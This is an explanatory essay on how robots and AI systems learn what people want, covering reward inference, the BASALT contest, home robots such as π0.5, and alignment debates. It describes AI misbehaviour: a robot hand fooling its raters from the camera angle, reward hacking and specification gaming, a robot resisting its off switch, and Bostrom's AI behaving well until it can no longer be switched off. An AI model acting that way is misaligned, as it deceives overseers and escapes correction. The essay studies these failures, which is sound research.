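This evidence can be strong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an owner who doesn't care about the vase would break it on 1 crossing of the room in 10, and a careful owner on 1 in 1,000. After 50 crossings, the vase would still be intact with probability 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%, if the owner is careless, and 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 95%, if the owner is careful. An intact vase is therefore about 185 times as likely with a careful owner, compared with only 1.1 times after a single crossing. If the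 vase is on a high shelf that nobody can knock, its survival isn't evidence of whether the owner cares about it.

The algorithm of Shah and colleagues does this for whole histories. Write s<sub>0</sub> for the room as the robot finds it and θ for a possible reward function. The probability of finding the room in that state is

p(s<sub>0</sub> | θ) = Σ p(history | θ),

where the sum runs over every history that could have ended in s<sub>0</sub>. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes the room most probable, then adds this inferred reward to a weighted copy of the written one. The researchers compared it with two kinds of impact measure in five grid worlds, one of which they ran with two different written rewards.

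| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Reward inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the shortest path | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| A moving toy train that breaks if the robot steps on it | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Apples to pick, but no written task | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| A train that needs a new battery, with a reward for keeping it running | pass | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | pass |
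| The same train, with no such reward | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| A vase far from where the person walked | fail | pass | pass | fail |

In the second test, the robot penalized for any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in one place. The apple and battery tests show this method's main advantage over impact measures. Two apples in a basket are evidence that somebody wanted apples picked, so the robot picked more. A missing battery and a running train are evidence that somebody wanted the train to run, but an impact measure counts using up a battery as damage. The robot also wrongly inferred that the person disliked having batteries around, because that explained the missing battery about as well as wanting the train to run.

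The robot failed the last test because the person never had a reason to go near the vase. Oddly, it passed when it no longer knew where the person had started. It then had to consider every possible starting point, and from some of them the person's shortest path would have gone through the vase.

In *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), the more effort it takes to keep a house in some state, the stronger the evidence that its owner wants it that way. Keeping a vase intact for years takes effort, but the vase gets dusty whether or not anybody wants it to. Dust is therefore weak evidence that the owner likes dust, and the robot has little reason to preserve it. The goal of cleaning still has to come from the written reward, because a messy room gives no sign that its owner wants it clean.

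Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. The robot must know exactly how its world works, and somebody must give it a list of relevant features, including the number of broken vases. It also needs to know roughly how long people have been acting in the room. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to leave alone, but it concludes that anybody who picked only two apples in that time can't care much about apples.

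Later work relaxed some of these requirements. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained a model to infer from a state the actions that probably led to it. Their system could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as one of many kinds of human choice, alongside comparisons and demonstrations. If a carpet on the way to the robot's goal shows no footprints and a paved path leads to the same place, people have probably chosen to stay off the carpet.

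### A robot that is unsure of its goal

All of these methods leave the robot somewhat uncertain about what people want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that designers should keep that uncertainty and use it. In his proposal, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It begins uncertain about what they are and learns about them from what people do.

Such a robot has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose the two-route robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the vase is worth 3 points to the owner and a 95% chance that it is worth nothing. Taking the short route instead of the long one gains 0.2 points if the vase is worthless and loses 2.8 if it isn't. The average gain is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 2.8 = 0.05 points, so if the robot can't ask, it takes the short route. If it can ask an owner who always answers correctly, it takes the short route only when the vase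 is worthless, and gains 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 points on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.14 points, or 1.4 minutes of the robot's time.

This also gives the coffee robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Russell's original robot was certain that only coffee mattered, so a person reaching for the switch was an obstacle. A robot that is uncertain about its goal would treat the same movement as evidence that fetching the coffee would do harm, in which case it should stop.

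The argument depends on the owner being a good enough judge. If a question takes a minute, the robot in the example should ask only if the owner answers wrongly less than about 12% of the time. The argument also depends on the robot being uncertain about the right things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't work well unless the range of rewards it considers includes a reasonable approximation to the true one. If none of the robot's candidate rewards accounts for lamps, it may ask about the vase, get a clear answer and then break the lamp without asking.

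### BASALT

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a contest for tasks with no obvious hand-specified reward, set in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. The design of a simpler game often reveals its goal. In many Atari games, for example, bad play gets an agent stuck or killed, so even an agent driven only by curiosity tends to score well. Minecraft's design favours none of the many goals its players pursue.

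Contestants had to build agents for four tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, penning two animals beside a village house, and building a new house in the style of the village. They received a short English description of each task and recordings of people doing it, and could use almost any method. People then watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt, and a rating system turned their choices into scores.

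The village tasks resemble the vase problem because the agent mustn't harm the village. The instructions for these tasks were for human readers, but the organisers of the 2022 contest still added examples of harm, such as damaging houses, attacking villagers and taking animals from existing pens.

KAIROS, the team that won the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition, combined hand-written rules with networks trained on demonstrations and about 82,000 labelled images. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that even the best agents found caves far less often than people do, and that nobody made much progress on building the house.

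The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time in all four tasks. Training the agent on that reward model didn't visibly improve it, so the team left the model out. Short of time, they had generated the preferences by rule instead of asking people, always ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. A network could learn to tell a person's play from a machine's without learning what makes a waterfall scenic. High accuracy on a set of comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is good enough to train on.

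In 2022 contestants could start from a large model that already knew how to move around Minecraft. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these average scores:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two skilled people | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 |
| Organisers' baseline, which imitated demonstrations | −0.32 |
| KAIROS, with a reward learned partly from comparisons | −0.36 |
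| KABasalt, with a reward learned from comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

The contest was designed to encourage learning from people, but the winning team, GoUp, wrote much of its solution by hand. It trained networks to recognise things like caves and flat ground, and wrote scripts for much of the rest, including the moves for building a house. The two teams in the table that learned rewards from comparisons did slightly worse than plain imitation, though the contest's advisers gave both teams research prizes. Contestants could use only ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on one graphics card, so the contest tested what small teams could do in 2022.

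Agents have since improved a great deal without scripts or rewards. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on thousands of hours of Minecraft and then on the BASALT demonstrations. The model generates a video of what an expert would do next, given what the agent sees. A second model predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that video, tries them, and learns from what happens. After five hours of play, this system had the highest success rate of the methods compared on the cave and waterfall tasks. The recordings take the place of a reward function, so the people who made the recordings set the agent's standard for a beautiful waterfall.

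### How learned rewards fail

The best-known failure comes from the early work on comparisons. A simulated robot hand had to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes fixing this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that viewers could judge depth.

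The white lines were an easy fix, but the assumption that people sometimes answer at random doesn't cover this kind of mistake, because most viewers will make it every time from that camera angle. A million more comparisons would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. A robot that sweeps dust under the rug could fool its owner in the same way.

A reward model can also go wrong even when people judge every clip correctly, because the clips show only some of the things an agent might do. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept some rallies going indefinitely. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

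The general name for this problem is *over-optimisation*. As training raises a policy's score from the reward model, the policy's true quality rises, levels off and may then fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in language models in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human judges. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

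Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much a given number of comparisons can achieve. In their mathematical model, the improvement in true quality is at most roughly

σ √(2 min{K, log M}),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible responses, K measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes log M, further training can't be relied on to help and may do harm. More data helps very slowly. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%.

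The derivation treats the quality of each response as independent of all the others, so learning about one vase reveals nothing about the next. Real reward models do generalise, which could make quality grow faster than the formula predicts. When Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, though, the best achievable quality grew at about the predicted rate. In many cases a plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fitted nearly as well. A 70-billion-parameter model made the comparisons, so the result still needs testing with human judges.

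Other work tries to get more out of the same data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes training several reward models and measuring uncertainty by how much their scores differ. This should help with the lamp, because the models have no evidence about it and their scores may well differ, but it won't help with the robot hand, because models trained on the same misleading videos will give similar scores. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, point out that most methods train the reward model on comparisons of whole clips but then use it to score single steps, which it does unreliably. Their method scores longer segments throughout and consistently did better on simulated robot arms and walking robots.

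A system that learns from people can also raise its score by changing them. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy its users. It could earn a high reward either by giving good directions or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Similarly, a cleaning robot that learned from its owner's complaints might do best by getting the owner used to dust. A robot that learns from the state of a room can also change its own evidence. If it broke the vase, threw away the pieces and then studied the room again, it would find no sign that anybody cared about vases. The method of Shah and colleagues avoids this by using only the room as the robot first finds it, but then it can't learn from anything the owner changes later.

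### Choosing the evidence and allowing for mistakes

Learning a reward from people saves the designer work. An hour of choosing between clips was enough to teach a backflip. An owner who would never have thought to list the lamp among the things to protect will still object to a clip in which the robot breaks it.

Somebody has to produce that clip, and the set of clips can be incomplete just as the list was. This problem is probably easier to solve, because a designer can have a simulator knock over objects at random and ask the owner about the results, without having thought of each object beforehand. The simulator must still contain a lamp, or something similar enough, but that is a practical difficulty, which better simulators and more varied homes should reduce.

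Allowing for people's mistakes is harder. An owner who walks into the vase and breaks it may not care about it, or may just be clumsy. In theory, even an owner who has kept a vase safe for 30 years might want it broken and keep failing to break it. An owner who wants the vase safe and succeeds would behave in exactly the same way, so no number of observations can show which explanation is true. The difficulty is therefore one of principle, but only for a robot that learns from behaviour and assumes nothing about people. Designers can reasonably assume that people mostly do what they want, which rules out the explanation that the owner wanted the vase broken.

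People still make ordinary systematic mistakes, such as misjudging depth on a screen or overlooking dust under a rug. A reward model that treats these mistakes as preferences is another imperfect proxy and can be hacked like any other. Designers can correct for the mistakes they know about by adding a second camera or a force sensor and checking people's judgments against it, but they have to suspect a mistake before they can choose the right sensor.

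## Home robots in 2026 and the common sense of language models

The best-documented home robots of 2026 contain no formula for a clean room. The owner gives a command in ordinary words, and the robot draws on recordings of other robots at work, people's ratings of those recordings, and text and pictures from the web. Two systems from 2023 were early attempts to use a language model's knowledge this way.

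### Two systems from 2023

In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them away. The owner types a few examples of where things go, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises the examples as a rule (light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet) and applies it to things the owner never mentioned. The robot learns which objects to place and which to toss in the same way, so an owner could protect a vase by giving an example of something fragile that should be placed.

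The researchers tested the language model on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places where things could go. These are its results for objects that were not among the owner's examples:

| What the language model had to go on | Objects assigned to the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense alone | 45.6% |
| The owner's examples | 78.5% |
| The owner's examples, summarised first as a rule | 91.2% |
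| A rule that a person wrote from the examples | 97.5% |

Guessing would have been right about 30% of the time, so common sense alone helped only a little. The language model's choices were sensible, but they weren't the ones this owner would have made. Even a better model would have made some mistakes, because general knowledge about shirts doesn't include which drawer a particular person keeps them in. But that is only a practical difficulty, since four to ten examples supplied most of the missing information.

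In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a language model, GPT-4, write the reward function. They gave it a description of the task and the source code of a simulator, and it wrote 16 reward functions. A learning algorithm trained a simulated robot on each one. They then gave GPT-4 a report on how the value of each term in the best function had changed during training, and it wrote 16 new versions. After five rounds, the best reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, which included walking and passing objects from hand to hand.

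Eureka could also start from an expert's reward function, and improved even poor ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. That fits the experiment with the hungry and thirsty agent, where experts often misjudged how their rewards would add up.

Eureka doesn't solve the problem of the vase, because it chooses between reward functions using a measure of success that people wrote. Suppose that measure covers only dust and cleaning time. GPT-4 may well add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot trained with that penalty would take two minutes longer and score lower, so Eureka would discard the penalty. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not match what people want. In one test, they replaced it with people's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting robot was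 slower but steadier, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

Later systems that write rewards in this way have the same weakness, as the robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm showed.

### Cleaning by imitation

Many recent home robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes in camera images and a command and produces movements. The company Physical Intelligence has described the training of several such models in detail. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained theirs in three steps:

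1. They started with a model that had already learned from images and text on the web.
2. They trained it to predict the movements in recordings of robots at work. About 400 hours came from wheeled robots with two arms doing chores in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples at this stage came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot and more web data. People had labelled the parts of longer jobs, so the model also learned that "clean the bedroom" involves steps such as picking up a pillow.
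3. They trained it further on recordings from homes, keeping only successful attempts below a certain length. They added sessions in which experts talked a robot through a job one step at a time.

When the finished robot hears a command, it produces the next step in words and then the movements for that step. Other makers' models also work in stages. Figure's *Helix*, for example, can break "clean the kitchen" into smaller tasks, according to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

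π0.5 was trained without a reward function, so "clean" means roughly what people had robots do when given that command. There is also no written instruction not to break things. The robot can pick up careful habits from the people who steered the robots in its training data, and the last step of training leaves out attempts that somebody judged unsuccessful. No separate program checks its movements for collisions.

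This kind of training doesn't reward a robot for finding shortcuts. If operators nearly always steered their robots around a vase, the robot will tend to do the same, even though no score depends on it. But the choice of recordings can still favor speed. In the two-route example, a five-minute limit on recordings would discard every one of the long route, which takes six minutes. The robot would then learn only from recordings in which a vase was broken, unless someone had marked those as failures.

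Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, and it consistently succeeded at jobs such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. In mock homes, a version trained on data from 104 places did about as well as one trained on data from those same homes. This is good evidence that designers don't have to describe each new house to the robot.

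The web data seems to supply some of the robot's common sense. Leaving it out made no significant difference to how well the robot did chores in the mock homes, but made the robot significantly worse at following commands about kinds of object it had never handled. The web data should therefore help the robot recognise a plant that somebody brings home next year, although recognising the plant is only part of knowing not to throw it away.

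### A written reward with human judges

Imitation alone can't make a robot better than the people it copies. To go further, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, brought back a reward function. It is short enough to give in full:

- 0 for the last step of a successful attempt
- −C for the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number
- −1 for every other step

The same three lines are used for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. They favour finishing quickly and penalise failure, but they don't define success. People watch each attempt and judge its quality in several respects, and the researchers combine these judgements to label the attempt a success or a failure.

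A second neural network learns to predict how many steps remain until the job is done. If an action's result beats this network's prediction by a large enough margin, the action is labeled positive in the training data. Otherwise it is labeled negative. The robot learns from both kinds, and when it is put to use, it is instructed to take positive actions.

Experts can also take over from the robot to correct a mistake, and the method always labels their actions as positive. An expert who knocks over a vase while rescuing a shirt would therefore teach the robot to do the same. Amin and colleagues say the rule is reasonable if experts always make good corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, keeps the rule in the version of the method it uses for comparison.

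In the two-route example, with one step per minute, the short route earns about −4 and the long one about −6. The robot learns to take the short route and break the vase unless the raters count a broken vase as a failure, which lowers the short route's score to about −4 − C. A rater who sees the pieces can count it as a failure even if nobody listed the vase beforehand. For the espresso task, the definition of success already ruled out critical mistakes such as spilling the coffee.

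The verdict has only two values, though, so it can't show how bad a failure was. The penalty is C whether the robot folds a shirt too slowly or tears it. Under this reward function, one torn shirt scores better than two slow ones. The designers could fix this by giving different failures different penalties, but they would then have to decide how much worse a torn shirt is.

After this training, the robot completed more than twice as many jobs per hour on the hardest tasks and failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at everything except the hardest laundry. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

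In one experiment, researchers changed the robot's standard for folding a T-shirt. A fold now counted only if the collar was centred and facing up, and they laid the shirt out in a way that often led the robot to get this wrong. The new standard can be stated in one sentence, but it took two rounds of 600 attempts each to teach the robot to meet it 97% of the time.

### Asking for good work

The next model in the series, which Ai, Amin and colleagues describe in *π0.7*, learns from bad work as well as good. People scored the quality of the recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the parts where the robot made a mistake. The model trains on the recordings together with these labels and the length of each recording. When the robot is in use, the model's instructions always specify a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of the recordings of that task reached.

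These labels let the model learn from much more data. In a test with laundry, adding poorer recordings kept improving the model that saw the labels, but could make a model without them worse. The labels also partly replace the owner's standards with those of strangers, since a quality of 5 means whatever the people who scored the recordings thought it meant. A robot could break a vase behind a shirt and still get a 5 if the scorers watched only the shirt.

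π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks it had trained on, but only 60 to 80% of the time at new tasks, or at known tasks with an unfamiliar robot body. An owner would notice the difference. If each chore succeeds 80% of the time, and the chores are independent, a robot will get through a list of ten without a failure only about 11% of the time. At 90%, it will do so about 35% of the time.

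Long tasks are hard for other systems too. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested systems on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning team adapted π0.5 and scored about 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

Telling the robot more can help a great deal. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a plainer account of the same model, describes a robot that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and didn't finish, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the company trained the part of the system that chooses the steps, and the robot could then do the job alone. The company found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in its training data, so most of the robot's knowledge of air fryers must have come from somewhere else. The person only had to explain the task, much as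 one would to a guest who had never used the appliance, and didn't have to write a reward function.

### Common sense and obedience

A robot's knowledge of what people usually want can conflict with what it is told to do. Ai and colleagues tested this with a task they called "reverse bussing". In the training data, robots that cleared a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub for washing. In the test, a person told the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. Earlier models tended to sort the items as in the training data, while π0.7 was much better at following the instruction.

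The researchers count this as progress, and for most purposes it is, because a robot that ignores unusual commands is of little use to an owner with unusual wishes. But ignoring those commands also protected the dishes from an owner's mistakes. An owner who mixes up two words may now lose the plates, whereas a human cleaner would probably ask, "Are you sure?" A robot that is uncertain about its goal, as Russell proposes, would also have a reason to ask, but nothing in the training of π0.7 described here gives it one.

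Other tests directly measure whether a model can recognise danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, first released in 2025, includes questions based on real scenes and on hospital injury reports. A good score would be evidence that a model knows, for example, that a cloth shouldn't lie on a hot stove. To act on that knowledge, a robot must also notice the cloth, connect it with what it is about to do and move its arm accordingly. A safety test of the whole robot would require putting a cloth on the stove and recording what the robot does.

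These results bear on Peter Hankins's argument that tidying as people would wish takes human-level understanding. Robots can now tidy rooms they have never seen, though they plainly lack much of what people understand. They aren't yet as reliable as a competent human cleaner, so a defender of the argument can still attribute the gap to the robots' lack of understanding. The closest comparison with people was a test in which π0.7 folded shirts using a large pair of industrial arms it had never used for laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who were also new to folding shirts with those arms. But the operators were steering an awkward machine and would surely have done better with their own hands.

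### Robots for sale and for hire

Some of these machines have reached customers. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen and take out the trash?* reports that in July 2026 Tau Robotics announced a San Francisco trial open to 1,000 households. A humanoid robot vacuums, cleans kitchen counters and takes out the rubbish for $30 an hour. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, and experts told CBS News that wider use would take years.

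Owners of cheaper robots do more of the teaching themselves. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Nori A3, which costs $1,688 and can learn tasks from its users. Its maker planned a second batch of just 100 for the autumn. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its latest models to outside developers, who could upload their own recordings to train the models further.

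A paid trial shows that some people will let a robot into their homes, but it doesn't show how often the robot breaks things. A trial of this size could also easily miss a pattern in rare accidents.

### Wrong goals and clumsy hands

When a home robot fails, it may have been trying to do the wrong thing, or it may have tried to do the right thing and fumbled. Wu and colleagues recorded enough detail to separate the two. Their robot had to put away 240 objects in real rooms, and it put 85% of them in the right place. The percentages they give for each stage account for the other 36:

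| What went wrong | Number of objects |
|---|---|
| The overhead camera didn't find the object | 18 |
| The robot mistook it for another kind of object | about 10 |
| The language model chose the wrong place, or the wrong way to handle it | 0 |
| The robot failed to carry out the movement | about 8 |

All of these failures came from seeing and handling objects, and better cameras and grippers should reduce them. In the written scenarios, where nothing had to be seen or picked up, the language model still put 8.8% of objects in the wrong place. Most of those errors came from the model's poor summaries of the owner's examples, since the error rate fell to 2.5% when a person wrote the summaries.

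Amin and colleagues found a similar pattern in box assembly, where most failures happened because the robot ran out of time. The collar experiment was closer to a case of a wrong goal, because a robot that folds a shirt neatly with the collar facing down can fold shirts but is aiming for the wrong result.

These figures probably understate how often robots have the wrong goal, because the tests mostly measure whether a robot finished the job. The main score for π0.5 was roughly the percentage of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. Such a score is good at detecting a dropped plate but much worse at detecting harm to things that aren't part of the task, such as the vase. To measure such harm, researchers could photograph the whole room before and after each job and ask the owner which changes were unwelcome.

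### Garfinkel's expectation six years later

In 2020, Garfinkel expected that capable cleaning robots would come only after something better than hand-written rewards, and he was largely right about that order. π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes without a reward function, and the later models in the series rely on demonstrations, commands and human ratings. Eureka showed that a language model can write better reward code than experts, but only in simulation, on tasks where people had already supplied a measure of success.

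Imitation is clearly one of the methods he meant, and companies have since made the recordings he thought builders might lack. The training of π\*0.6 began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Learning from text on the web is a less obvious case, because nobody collected that text to teach robots what their owners want. But people wrote it, and it saves the designer from having to explain what a dish or a laundry basket is, so it seems fair to count this as another way of learning from people.

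π\*0.6 has a hand-written reward function, but human raters decide what counts as success. So the function isn't an exception to Garfinkel's point, which was about formulas meant to define a clean house.

The record gives less support to his explanation. He thought hand-written rewards would fail because they leave out too much of what people care about. Yet Amin and colleagues could define success with a T-shirt in one sentence: the robot had to fold it and stack it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. But they needed raters to check whether this had happened. Learning by trial and error is also slow on a real robot, which may have to practise for a very long time before it happens to fold a shirt. Makers might therefore have turned to imitation even if they had had a perfect reward function.

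An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could take a robot that has already learned to clean by imitation and put two copies of it in a simulator that measures everything in the house. They would train one copy on the best reward function a team can write and the other on people's ratings. If the first copy did more unwelcome damage, the difficulty would be in deciding what to reward, since the team had every measurement it wanted. If the two did equally well, the makers of home robots have probably lacked sensors and practice.

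Garfinkel also expected that builders who couldn't give a robot a suitable goal would end up with no product rather than a destructive one. The failures reported so far fit this expectation, since they are mostly unfinished chores and misplaced objects. But few homes have these robots yet, and none of the robots is capable enough to test what he said about very powerful systems.

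## From cleaning a house to the final goals of advanced AI

No home robot in 2026 could threaten anybody's survival, but people have long used stories like the one about the broken vase to argue that a far more capable machine could. In these stories, somebody gives a machine a simple command, and the machine obeys it in a way nobody wanted. The details the command leaves out matter more as the machine gains more ways to act.

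### Commands carried out literally

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined programmers who give a very powerful AI the final goal of making people smile. They expect it to tell jokes, but it could paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with those muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) discusses several such repairs. They fail in the same way as the penalty that saved the vase but left the owner without a lamp.

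Bostrom thought a modest target would not solve the problem either. An AI that only has to make a million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it has a reason to make more, or to build a huge computer to check its count.

He wrote that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but its final goal would still be the one in its code. It would care about what its programmers meant only as a means to that goal, for instance so that it could behave as they hoped until they could no longer switch it off.

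Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that even making paperclips is a complicated goal. A programmer would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long. If a paperclip counted only when somebody might use it, a machine that makes paperclips would be much less dangerous, because it would have to leave some paper and some people.

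### The cauldron and the strawberry

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, used an example from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. In a 2017 talk at Google, published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he treated the broom as a program that chooses actions by their expected score. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the same scoring rule in an earlier talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, and remarked that it seems harmless because it concerns only one cauldron.

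Soares gave two reasons for the flood. The first, which also applies to the vase, is that the score leaves out other things Mickey cares about. Soares's fuller version subtracts 10 points for a flooded workshop and a million if somebody dies, adds 0.2 if the result is funny, and ends with "and a whole lot more".

The second reason is that the broom tries to maximize its expected score. If it estimates a 99.9% chance that the cauldron is full, it can still gain a little by adding more water in case of a leak. The two-route robot avoids this because it loses points for the time it takes. Suppose it gets its 10 points only if the room is really clean, and it estimates a 99.9% chance that it is. Raising that to 99.99% would add 0.009 points on average, so with a penalty of 0.1 points a minute, more checking would help only if it took less than about five seconds. Without the penalty, the robot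 would go on checking for as long as it could become any more certain.

Soares also said that he could not build a smarter-than-human AI that would "put a strawberry on a plate without producing any catastrophic side-effects", however large a computer he had. He compared this with chess before Claude Shannon's work on computer chess, when people didn't know how to use even an unlimited computer to play well. A programmer today could use one to search every possible game. By Soares's own account, then, the difficulty could still be practical, because more research might supply the missing idea, though more computing power would not.

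Yudkowsky has used a harder version, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires great ability, and stopping afterwards would show that people can direct that ability. One critic objected that this is an unnatural goal, because an AI that shared human values would be unlikely to do nothing while people it could help were dying. Failure at this task might therefore be weak evidence that an AI would fail at goals people really have.

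In the same talk, Soares said that people would have to build systems that learn human values, because nobody could write them all down. He compared this with recognising cats. Programmers never managed to describe a cat well enough for a computer to find one in a picture, but they did build systems that learn to recognise cats from examples.

### Whether a language model changes the argument

In 2014, the computer scientist Richard Loosemore criticized the stories about AIs that take commands literally. Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* illustrates Loosemore's objection with an AI that must pass a series of tests before anyone gives it a grand goal. It has to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights and write a sonnet, and each task requires it to work out what the programmer means. An AI that took "make people happy" to mean a permanent drip of dopamine would already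 have failed these tests, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

Sotala accepted this and distinguished two claims that he thought were conflated in the stories. The first is that an AI can do harm merely by being indifferent to something people value. The second is that making an AI care about human values in the right way is very difficult. The stories illustrate the first claim but don't establish the second.

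By 2023, people could type a request to OpenAI's GPT-4 and usually get what they meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished three things that people might want from an AI system:

- It understands human values well enough to predict what people would approve of.
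- It gives people a usable function, which they can ask how good any outcome is and which answers about as well as an ordinary person.
- It cares about those values and acts on them.

According to Barnett, MIRI had said that the second and third would be hard, but had never said this of the first. He thought GPT-4 came close to providing the second. An AI that only understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gives its judgements in plain English. An owner could describe the two routes and ask which one the robot should take, without assigning the vase a numerical value. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

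Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligent machine to predict people's judgements easily. He thought the hard part was getting those judgements into its preferences, and that their complexity mattered because it made this harder. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but they would not bring it much closer to working.

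Others asked whether, if a language model can judge outcomes, a programmer only has to write a short instruction to consult it. A sceptic answered that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. The reply was that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

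Yudkowsky also objected that any such function has to exist in the physical world, where the AI can interfere with it. If the function is a person pressing a button, the AI might drug the person. Barnett was more hopeful, because judging work is usually easier than doing it, and people can use other AI tools to help them judge.

An adequate judge may make a poor reward function even without deliberate interference. GPT-4 may be right about nearly every case people think to ask about, but a system trained on its judgments could still learn to exploit its mistakes, as with any learned reward.

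### What the older texts said

The older texts support part of each side's account. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a device that grants a wish to get someone's mother out of a burning building, regardless of whether she survives. It argues that people value too many things to fit into a wish. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the essay concerned the complexity of what people must get an AI to want, and had never been about what an AI could understand.

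Bostrom's book also makes both points. It says that the AI may know what its programmers meant, and that coding a complete set of human goals by hand "appears to be hopelessly out of reach", a passage Petersen quotes. A 2017 MIRI research agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, says that it is not enough for a system to work out the intended goals, but it also calls writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". Soares wanted work both on learning values and on connecting them to the part of the system that chooses actions.

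These writers therefore did present specification as a serious problem, as Barnett says, but Yudkowsky is also right that they never thought solving it would be enough. They do seem to have misjudged the timing. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general scientific ability. The timing matters because a system that understands people can help with alignment only if it arrives before the dangerous systems do.

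The best evidence for Barnett's reading comes from the household robot. In 2019, Shah and Krasheninnikov proposed that robots learn from the state of a room. They began by wishing for robots that do chores, then warned that such a robot would break things because its reward function left them out. They said they did not mean robots that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

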